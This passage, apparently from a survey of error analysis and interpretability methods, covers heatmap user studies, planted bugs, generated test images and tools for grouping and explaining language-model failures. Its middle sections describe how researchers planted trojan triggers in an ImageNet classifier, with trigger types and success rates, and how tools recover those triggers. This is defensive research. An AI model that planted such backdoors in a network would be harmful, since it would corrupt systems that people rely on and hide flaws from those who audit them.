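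These scores are low because the network was wrong on two thirds of the images, so always answering "no" would have scored about 67%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for unaltered images, weighted by how often each type occurs in the original data. On ImageNet, the network alone reached 80.8% with a rule that accepted only confident answers. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%, so heatmaps did help with ordinary photographs. On dogs, the network alone reached 81.1%. People with heatmaps did worse, while people with similar images did slightly better (82.9%).

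The team repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right on 138 of 180 questions (76.7%), and the five who saw GradCAM were right on 102 of 150 (68.0%). If each answer counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.767 × 0.233 / 180 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 150) ≈ 0.049,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 18 points. The result agrees with the larger experiment but is weak evidence by itself.

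Nguyen and colleagues found similar images using activations from ResNet-34's last convolutional layer. The similar images were therefore another kind of explanation, presenting information from inside the network as pictures instead of heatmaps. This means the study compared different kinds of explanation, not interpretability with its absence.

The task also differs from error analysis, because participants judged one answer at a time and never had to describe a weakness of the network. The study is more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a classifier's answer in daily use. Still, the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the network was right or wrong, which suggests caution about heatmaps in general.

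### Real and synthesised images

Feature synthesis also has an alternative, which is to look for real photographs that strongly activate part of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested which of the two is more informative.

The experiment used feature maps from Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in different parts of an image. For each question, a participant saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

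In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with real reference images and 82% with synthesised ones. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants had similar results. People familiar with such networks did no better than those without experience. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for real images and 65% for synthesised ones.

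Synthesised images were clearly informative, but real ones were better. Part of this advantage may come from the study's design, because participants chose between two photographs from the same collection as the real reference images. The design also favoured high scores in general, because one photograph activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly.

Borowski and colleagues selected the real images by measuring the network's activations, so their method was also white-box. A developer examining part of a network can conclude that it is better to start with the held-out photographs that activate that part most than with synthesised images.

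### Planted bugs

Other experiments resemble the search for failure modes more closely, because the researchers planted a flaw and tested whether explanations revealed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images in which they had placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they showed it pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals. It classified 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training.

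This is an extreme case of the problem with held-out data. A test set made in the same way would contain no bird in front of bamboo, so slicing could not reveal the flaw, but the heatmaps did. The team compared 15 kinds of heatmap with a map of the background's influence. The visual similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

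Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The team trained another network after changing 10% of the training labels, then compared its heatmaps for the mislabelled images with heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. Their similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person probably could not tell from a heatmap that a training label was wrong. Some kinds of heatmap also stayed the same when the team erased what the network's higher layers had learned.

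A good heatmap does not guarantee that a person will draw the right conclusion from it. In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold classifiers of dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

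| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people were more doubtful about the classifier that relied on backgrounds than about the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they gave both the same median rating. Most people said the heatmaps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier that relied on backgrounds. They rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels more firmly, usually citing its predictions. They had noticed its mistakes, which is what error analysis relies on.

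### Flaws that nobody suspects

The people in these studies did not necessarily know what kind of flaw to look for, which matters. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared known and unknown flaws. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

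The spurious score measured how much a classifier relied on a signal. It was the share of images that the classifier moved into the class linked to the signal when the signal was added. The test used only images that had lacked the signal and that the classifier had not already assigned to that class. A classifier with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and one with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

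The team tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a property that the user defines, such as "has a hospital tag". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. They asked three questions about these methods:

- Does an explanation of an image with the signal point to the signal?
- For images without the signal, do explanations of the spurious classifier differ from those of the normal one?
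- For images with the signal, does an explanation wrongly suggest that the normal classifier relies on it?

When the spurious signal was known and visible, both heatmaps and concept activation could detect it, though they were less effective when the signal was a blurred background. When the signal was unknown and the images did not contain it, none of the methods could reliably distinguish a classifier that relied on it from a normal one. Heatmaps also produced false alarms by highlighting signals that the normal classifier did not use.

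The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate classifiers of dog breeds. Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, a concept activation result, a training point ranking or, in the control group, only the predictions. Without the warning, none of the explanations effectively helped people detect the flaw. With the warning, only concept activation showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible signals.

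These results are compatible with the discovery of the copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at heatmaps of horse images that contained the tag, and a heatmap can only highlight a tag that is in the image. The tag was also visible, well away from the horse and obviously irrelevant, and the people looking at it were experts in the method. Investigators are much less likely to discover the signal a classifier relies on if they examine images without it, or if it is as diffuse as blur.

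*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the more pessimistic reading, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A high score would not settle whether an explanation helps in practice, because users can overlook information it contains. The study of 200 people, by contrast, examined what users noticed. These experiments all date from 2020 to 2022, so they don't settle how well newer methods or networks would do.

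Explanations are also less useful than they seem when the user already suspects the flaw. Concept activation requires the user to name the signal in advance. A user who can name it can often add it to some images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues first decided which classifiers relied on a spurious signal. This test directly measures the signal's effect on predictions, while a heatmap can highlight a signal that has no effect.

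Suppose each wildlife camera prints its name in the corner of its photographs, and one camera stands beside a fox den. A developer suspects that the network relies on the name. To test this, the developer could take 400 photographs from other cameras, all of which the network classified as something other than "fox", and replace the printed name with the den camera's. If the network now classifies 352 of them as "fox", the spurious score is 0.88. As a control, the developer could insert the name of a camera that rarely photographs foxes. If only 12 classifications change to "fox", the den camera's name is the cause, and a heatmap would add little.

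Heatmaps are more useful to a developer with no such suspicion. The most promising ones to examine are for fox images that the network classified correctly, since error analysis provides the least information about these. The developer could group the heatmaps as SpRAy does and look for groups in which the relevant pixels are outside the animal. If the heatmaps in one group highlight the printed name, the next step is the same replacement test, because the network might not actually rely on the name.

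## Red-teaming for failures the held-out data does not contain

Suppose the wildlife network classifies any photograph containing a bicycle as "deer". If the validation set has no bicycles, there are no such errors to read or group, and no heatmap can highlight a bicycle. The rarer the trigger (the feature that sets off the failure), the more likely the validation set is to lack it. If one photograph in 20,000 contains a bicycle, a random sample of 8,000 has a 67% chance, (1 − 1/20,000)⁸⁰⁰⁰, of containing none. Error analysis and explanations computed on a dataset share this limit because both start from inputs the developer already has.

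Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Held-out examples are still useful in this search. A developer can alter photographs that the network classifies correctly, or combine pieces of existing photographs in new ways, such as by placing a bicycle from a street scene in a forest clearing. A developer can also use held-out photographs to test a suspected trigger, such as the den camera's name. The hard part is thinking of what to try. Feature synthesis tools are meant to help by constructing inputs that produce a chosen output.

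### Twelve planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools help people find the triggers for trojans, which are flaws planted in a network so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen wrong output. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. Because they had planted the trojans themselves, they knew the right answers and could score each tool.

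They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images and training the network for two more passes over the full set. The network's accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type (four of each) | Change to the training data | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into an image and change the label | Smiley face → bullfrog | 92–98% |
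| Style | Redraw the whole image in another texture and change the label | Elephant skin → ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Change the label of images that already contain an object | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

The success rate is the share of validation images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the rest worked only on images of one class, to represent failures that need a combination of features. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. To keep the star from affecting other classes, the team also pasted it into images of those classes and left their labels unchanged.

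### Saliency maps with the trigger in view

The first experiment gave saliency methods an advantage, because the images contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues applied 16 methods to 100 images with patch triggers, using two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each saliency map and a mask showing where the patch was. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using any information from the network.

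Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, beat it consistently. Five others were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The team warns that occlusion has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features.

The correlation is a strict measure, since a map that marked only the eyes of the smiley face would score poorly even though it might be enough of a hint for a person. But a developer who has a collection of smiley-face images that the network classifies as bullfrogs has little need for a hint. In an interview with the podcast host Filan, Casper says that analysing such data directly would probably be simpler and better than a saliency method. This fits the earlier finding that similar images helped people judge ImageNet predictions more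 than heatmaps did.

### Nine ways to synthesise a trigger

In the second experiment, the tools had no images containing the triggers. The team compared nine methods:

- TABOR looks for a pattern that changes the network's answer to the target class, with penalties that keep the pattern small.
- Feature visualisation, in four versions, constructs an image that strongly activates either the output for the target class or internal units that contribute to it.
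- An adversarial patch is a small picture whose pixels an algorithm adjusts until pasting it into many different images produces the target class.
- Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions, are patches made by adjusting an image generator instead of individual pixels, which makes them look more like real objects.
- SNAFUE, which the team introduced, replaces synthesised patches with real images that have a similar effect.

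Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the best ten. They then surveyed 1,000 people. Each of the nine methods had 100 people who saw only its images, and the remaining 100 people saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose which of eight triggers they thought the images resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. The best were SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation and the two generator-based methods. Visualising internal units worked less well than visualising the output for the target class. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked on the style trojans.

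These scores could understate what the tools can do, because the participants did not know how the methods worked. For the fork trojan, one generator-based method produced an image that looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people chose "bowl". Casper told Filan that someone used to such images would probably have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork, and called the results "a probable floor".

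Other features of the test made it easier than a real search. A picture could earn credit by resembling the correct option slightly more than the other seven, but a real investigator has no list of options. The team suspects this happened with some of TABOR's images, because they looked essentially like noise. The team also gave the tools the target class and, for half of the patch and style trojans, the class of image that the trigger affected. A developer who knew neither would have to search 1,000 possible targets, or 999,000 pairs of source and target classes.

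### How SNAFUE works

Synthesised images are often hard to describe. Even when a person recognises something in one, the network may be responding to a different pattern in the same image. SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) therefore looks for real images that affect the network in the same way. In one case, it found that pasting a picture of a cat into a photograph of a photocopier could make a network classify it as a printer. The search has six steps:

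1. Use an image generator to synthesise ten patches that make the network answer "printer" when pasted into photographs of photocopiers.
2. Pass these patches and about 265,000 real images through the network, and record the activations just before the output layer as an embedding of each.
3. Give more weight to activations that are consistent across the synthetic patches. If an activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the ten, its weight is max(0, 1 − σ/μ). With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Patches that fool the network more effectively also count for more.
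4. Select the 300 real images whose embeddings are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. Leave out any image for which "printer" is already among the network's ten most likely classes, since a picture of a printer would be no surprise.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 validation photographs of photocopiers, at random positions, and keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "printer".
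6. Have a person look for what the ten images have in common.

SNAFUE uses held-out images from ImageNet's validation set both as some of its candidate patches and as the photographs on which it measures the patches' effect.

Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on a smaller network, ResNet-18, using nine cases in which earlier researchers had fooled an ImageNet classifier by pasting one natural image into another. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine without human help, and most resembled the ones people had found.

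The team then paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, and found ten patches for each pair. Of these 50,000 patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4% in a control test that used patches cut from photographs of the target class. When the team tried to make the network classify clothing as unrelated classes such as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE is therefore better at finding what pushes an image into a similar class than at finding arbitrary failures.

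SNAFUE also cannot find a feature that is missing from all its candidate images, as *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges. Even when the team added the four actual patch triggers to the candidates, only two appeared in the final ten. Some sets of ten images have no obvious feature in common, and others have several. In one set, several images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and it was unclear which mattered. Counterfactual edits could help separate these features.

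### Whether error analysis would have found the trojans

The experiments compare the tools with each other and with an edge detector, but not with a person reading the network's errors. The patch and style trojans would cause no errors on ordinary validation images, because those images do not contain the triggers. The natural-feature trojans could, because their triggers (forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts) appear in ordinary photographs.

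A rough calculation suggests that error analysis would have worked well on these. The team relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 33 of them contain one. The fork trigger succeeds 30.8% of the time, so the network would classify about 10 of those images as cicadas. The validation set has only 50 real cicadas, so anyone looking through the false alarms for "cicada" would probably notice the forks. The other three triggers would each cause 12 to 14 such errors. A developer would not know in advance to look at cicadas, but the synthesis tools did not have to find the target class either, because it was given to them.

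In the interview with Filan, Casper describes the natural-feature trojans as the most relevant to practical debugging, because they resemble the biases that real datasets create. Held-out data would probably reveal these trojans, and the study does not show that synthesis would find them more easily. Synthesis has a clearer advantage for the four patch trojans, but a developer with the altered training data could have found even these by looking through the images labelled "bullfrog", some of which contained a smiley face.

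Casper and colleagues caution that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. Success on the benchmark may therefore overstate how well a tool would work in practice. They also say that a poor score is not necessarily strong evidence against a tool, since the study used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions.

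### The 2024 competition

The team later invited others to do better in a competition, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One challenge was to beat the best earlier method, which people had used to identify 49% of the triggers. The other was to discover, by any means, four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

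| Method | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains an image generator to make patches | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by their effect on the target class | 4 |
| FEUD | Synthesises a trigger, captions it and redraws it | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthesises varied images of the target class | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Finds real images that act like synthesised patches | 1 |

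MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists RFLA-Gen2 first, with a new record. Style trojans remained hard to find. Descriptions from a single method also varied in quality. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), FEUD's caption for the fork trigger describes a fork on a plate, but its caption for the apple trigger mentions only "a blue and green object".

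The two methods that found all four secrets, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compare the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs uses CLIP to translate a word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how strongly a change in that direction would affect the target class. It repeats the measurement on a clean ImageNet network to separate the trigger from the ordinary features of the class. Developers looking for a naturally occurring bug usually can't make this comparison, because they have no copy of the network known to be free of the bug.

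By the same rough calculation as before, each secret trigger would have caused 6 to 13 errors on the validation set. The competition report does not describe any entrant examining these errors. RFLA-Gen2 came closest, because it considered which classes the trojaned network had begun to confuse with the target.

### Generating new test images

More recent work often generates whole test images instead of patches. *LANCE* (2023) and *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) start from existing images and use a language model to decide what to change. *DILLEMA* begins with a caption of the original image, such as "a yellow bird on a twig". The language model identifies details that can change without affecting the correct label, suggests alternatives and writes a new caption, such as one with a blue bird. An image generator then redraws the picture to fit the new caption, using the outlines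 in the original to keep objects in place.

They made 125,000 images this way and tested three ImageNet classifiers on them. The average error rate was 47.0%, compared with 3.1% on the original test images. Classifiers of this kind usually get roughly 20% to 30% of ImageNet's validation images wrong, so 3.1% is surprisingly low and the fifteenfold increase is hard to interpret.

Some of the new errors are not real, because the generated image does not match its label. Baresi and colleagues showed people 100 generated images that ResNet-18 had misclassified, and people judged only 82.7% to match their labels. In a random sample of 300 generated images, the figure was 99.7%. These results are hard to reconcile. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.3% of the generated images, so if 17.3% of those had wrong labels, at least 9% of all the generated images should have had wrong labels, compared with 0.3%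 in the random sample.

A network can also fail on a generated image just because it looks artificial. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that most of the failures are genuine because people can still recognise the objects. That is not conclusive, since a network may be sensitive to artefacts that people ignore. A better control would be to generate each image again from its unchanged caption. If the network fails on that version too, the blue feathers did not cause the failure.

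Searching directly for failures makes the labels less reliable still. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, introduce HyNeA, which generates an image from random noise and then adjusts the generator until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. A penalty on changes to the pixels helps to preserve the original object. They compared it with two earlier methods on ten ImageNet classes:

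| Method | Generated images that changed the classifier's answer | Images in which people still saw the original object |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 29% |

A classifier that stops calling a picture a pizza has not made a mistake if the picture no longer contains one. The second column is approximate because it comes from only 20 valid survey responses and covers just two classes for GIFTbench. The methods keep adjusting an image to make the classifier fail, so a high figure in the first column shows that failures exist but not how often they would occur in use.

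A more systematic approach is to vary one property of a scene at a time. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) trained a classifier on simple shapes and planted two problems in the training data. Each shape's horizontal position was always enough to identify it, and most orientations were missing. For each property, Sarkar calculated an F-statistic, which compares how much the classifier's loss varies between values of the property with how much it varies within them. An F-statistic near 1 means the property makes little difference to the loss.

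The test found significant effects of the two planted problems, orientation (45.9) and horizontal position (2.1), but also of size (5.8) and vertical position (1.5), where no problem had been planted. Retraining on images aimed at the two planted problems raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but adding random images from the full range of shapes and positions raised it to 82.4%. The diagnosis helped explain the failure but didn't lead to a better repair. The method also covers only properties that the image generator can vary, so it would miss the bicycle unless someone had thought to include bicycles.

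Language models can also search for failures in models that answer questions about images. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), one model learns to write questions that another answers incorrectly. A third model checks whether the questions are valid and whether the answers are correct. Without the validity check, the first model could succeed by writing questions that have no correct answer.

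### From generated images to real photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, avoid relying on artificial images by using them only as search queries, much as SNAFUE does. They looked for photographs in which a vision–language model reports an object that is not there. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause this mistake. The first version of the method searched a web-scale image collection using these descriptions. The second turned each description into an image and adjusted it to minimise

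−log P(the model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(a detector finds the object)).

The first term favours images in which the model reports the object. The second keeps the generator from drawing the object. Both versions then retrieved similar real photographs, kept those in which the model reported the object and the detector did not, and searched again for photographs similar to these. This second search shows whether a mistake extends to a whole group of images.

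Across three models, the descriptions led to 7,525 groups of photographs and the adjusted images led to 11,756, or 56% more. Together the groups contained about 950,000 photographs. Both versions started from the same descriptions and made the same number of initial queries, but only the adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so the comparison gives some indication of what that access adds. Some of the groups found with the adjusted images were also less predictable. A language model could guess that a water cannon would make a model predict "fireboat", but the adjusted images revealed that photographs of beads made one predict "leopard".

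The internals guided the search but did not explain why the model made the mistake. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in the photographs were of other kinds. The search kept only the failures, so measuring how often the model fails on beads in general still requires a new sample. Likewise, if the wildlife network classifies a generated picture of a bicycle as "deer", the developer should collect real photographs of bicycles from the cameras and add them to the held-out data.

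## Error analysis of language models, and what reading activations adds

The wildlife network chooses one of three labels, so a developer can tell at once whether it is wrong. A language model writes free text, which makes its errors harder to define, count and group. Researchers have adapted error analysis to free text and tested whether reading a model's activations helps explain what it does.

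### Scoring free text

Suppose a travel insurer uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Many answers to the same question would be acceptable, and a mostly correct answer can omit the one condition that matters. People may also disagree about how to judge an answer. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, points out that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

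Answers to the same question also vary, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the developer has to collect several answers to each question to measure its error rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 answers and 9 points with 30.

Nobody can read that many answers, so developers often have another language model, the judge, grade them. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the bad answers and, by mistake, a share f of the good ones. If e is the true error rate, then

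share flagged = t × e + f × (1 − e), so e = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of good ones (f = 0.1). If it flags 18% of all answers, the true error rate is 10%. Half of the flagged answers are then good, so a developer who groups them without checking will partly be studying the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. To estimate t and f, people need to grade a random sample of answers themselves.

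This correction fails if the judge does much worse on one kind of answer than on others. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) studied attacks on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On one class of attacks, the judge's estimate of the success rate differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which the attack actually ran. Saban could measure this because the agents worked in a sandbox that recorded what they did. When a program can check the outcome directly, using it is safer than using a judge.

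### Grouping failures by pattern, skill or cause

Some error patterns are simple enough to find with a text search. In one experiment in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen-7B, wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. Three search rules matched 51.7% of its errors, and one of them, a search for three operations that do not exist, matched 35.0%. Other errors did not fit any such rule.

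For failures without an obvious textual pattern, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of the skills that a benchmark tests. A language model describes the skill each question requires. The software embeds these descriptions, clusters them, and keeps dividing the clusters until every branch ends in a single question. The language model then names each branch by summarising the skills below it. On MATH, a set of maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

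EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a user-set threshold on that branch and on every sub-branch with enough questions. If the threshold is 60%, a score of 16 out of 40 is significantly below it, because a model with 60% accuracy would score that low only 0.8% of the time. The condition on sub-branches keeps EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra.

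The tests do not correct for the number of branches, so the reported weaknesses need checking on new questions. Zeng and colleagues did this and found that accuracy on the weak branches was generally still below the threshold. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at its weaknesses. This raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on mathematics problems in general did.

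A weak branch does not always reflect a weakness in the model. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, EvalTree found a branch on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

EvalTree groups questions, which shows where a model fails but not what went wrong in its answers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups the mistakes themselves. The software gives a language model each wrong answer, along with the reference answer and correct answers from other models if these exist. The language model lists what a correct answer requires, checks each requirement and labels the first major error. The software then merges the labels into categories. From about 7,000 failures by 83 models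 on 35 datasets, it produced 17 categories, including logical errors, miscalculations and missing required elements. On three difficult benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning.

To check the catalogue, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had another language model choose between the category assigned to an error and a random alternative. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and many of the random categories would be obviously wrong. More convincingly, the distribution of errors was similar to the one in a human analysis of GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark MMLU-Pro.

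A catalogue of errors has the same limitation as the 22 night photographs, because it leaves out the successes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 mistakes that three models made as meeting assistants. Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker accounted for 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes and 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's. The two models could still confuse speakers equally often if GPT-5.2-chat made more mistakes of other kinds.

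Saban groups tasks in a third way, mainly by which models fail on them. It sorted 1,253 tasks, each failed by at least one leading model, into 25 groups. Saban then used only 50 tasks, spread across these groups, to rank a new model's weaknesses. The rank correlation with the model's true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread across the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better than spreading them across the groups (0.76 against 0.74). Many of the groups also mix very different tasks, such as general-knowledge questions and programming exercises, so a group may predict failures well even if its tasks share no property that a person can name.

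Agents produce even more text. The record of a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of words and symbols. Transluce's tool Docent has a language model answer the same question about every record, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a later step that clusters the answers by root cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool can keep dividing the clusters until each is specific enough to act on. In one case, Transluce used Docent to find that InterCode, a test of computer skills, lacked software packages an agent needed. After Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, so about 30% of its failures had come from the test environment.

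### Active slice discovery

All of these methods involve a person only at the end. In active slice discovery, a person judges selected examples while the algorithm is still grouping failures. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The algorithm might next select another failure, in which GPT-5 answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person confirms that the two mistakes are alike, and the algorithm uses that judgment to choose the next example to show.

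Besides the usual inputs for slice discovery, the algorithm needs a few examples whose slice is already known and a limit on the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity. The algorithm worked best when it asked about the comments whose membership it was least sure of. For one slice, comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", they compared the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B with features from a sparse autoencoder:

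| Input | Slice classifier | Best accuracy | Comments labelled, of about 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw activations | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The sparse autoencoder helped the simpler classifier, but the best result came from raw activations. Both versions used Llama's activations, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary text embedding would have done as well. The accuracies are also hard to judge without knowing the size of the slice. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

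The slices were categories people had defined in advance. The scores measure how well the algorithm recovered them, not whether a model makes more errors on those comments. The algorithm needed only a few hundred labels to recover slices about a named group, such as women or Christians, probably because the comments share vocabulary. Slices based on readers' reactions were harder to recover.

### How CHIVE explains an unexpected response

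Once a developer has found a failure, the next task is to find its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automate counterfactual edits with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It is entirely black-box and has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations in a collection called WildChat, and collect 30 responses to each.
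2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit it collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for each.
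4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

The yes-or-no question stays the same, so the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour to suit its hypothesis. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15.

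An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The runs used for evaluation averaged $1.90, with $0.96 for the investigation itself, $0.75 for verification and $0.20 for screening. Another investigator model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma stated that it returned 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

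| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

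Gemma apparently relied on the names, which together suggest the limits of a range, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly. The rest of the script made no difference. The drop to 73% after adding a comment could be due to chance.

A model's own account of its reasoning might have been an easier source of explanations, but it can be wrong. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. With the show at the end of the list instead of the beginning, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

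CHIVE's explanations are about what in the prompt drives a behaviour, not how the network computes its response. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured results of the edits as correct answers. The investigator selects unusual behaviour, so the results do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

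### Three tools that read activations

CHIVE produces thousands of experiments with known results. Karvonen and colleagues used them to test three white-box tools. One was the sparse autoencoder, and the other two are newer tools that write sentences describing activations.

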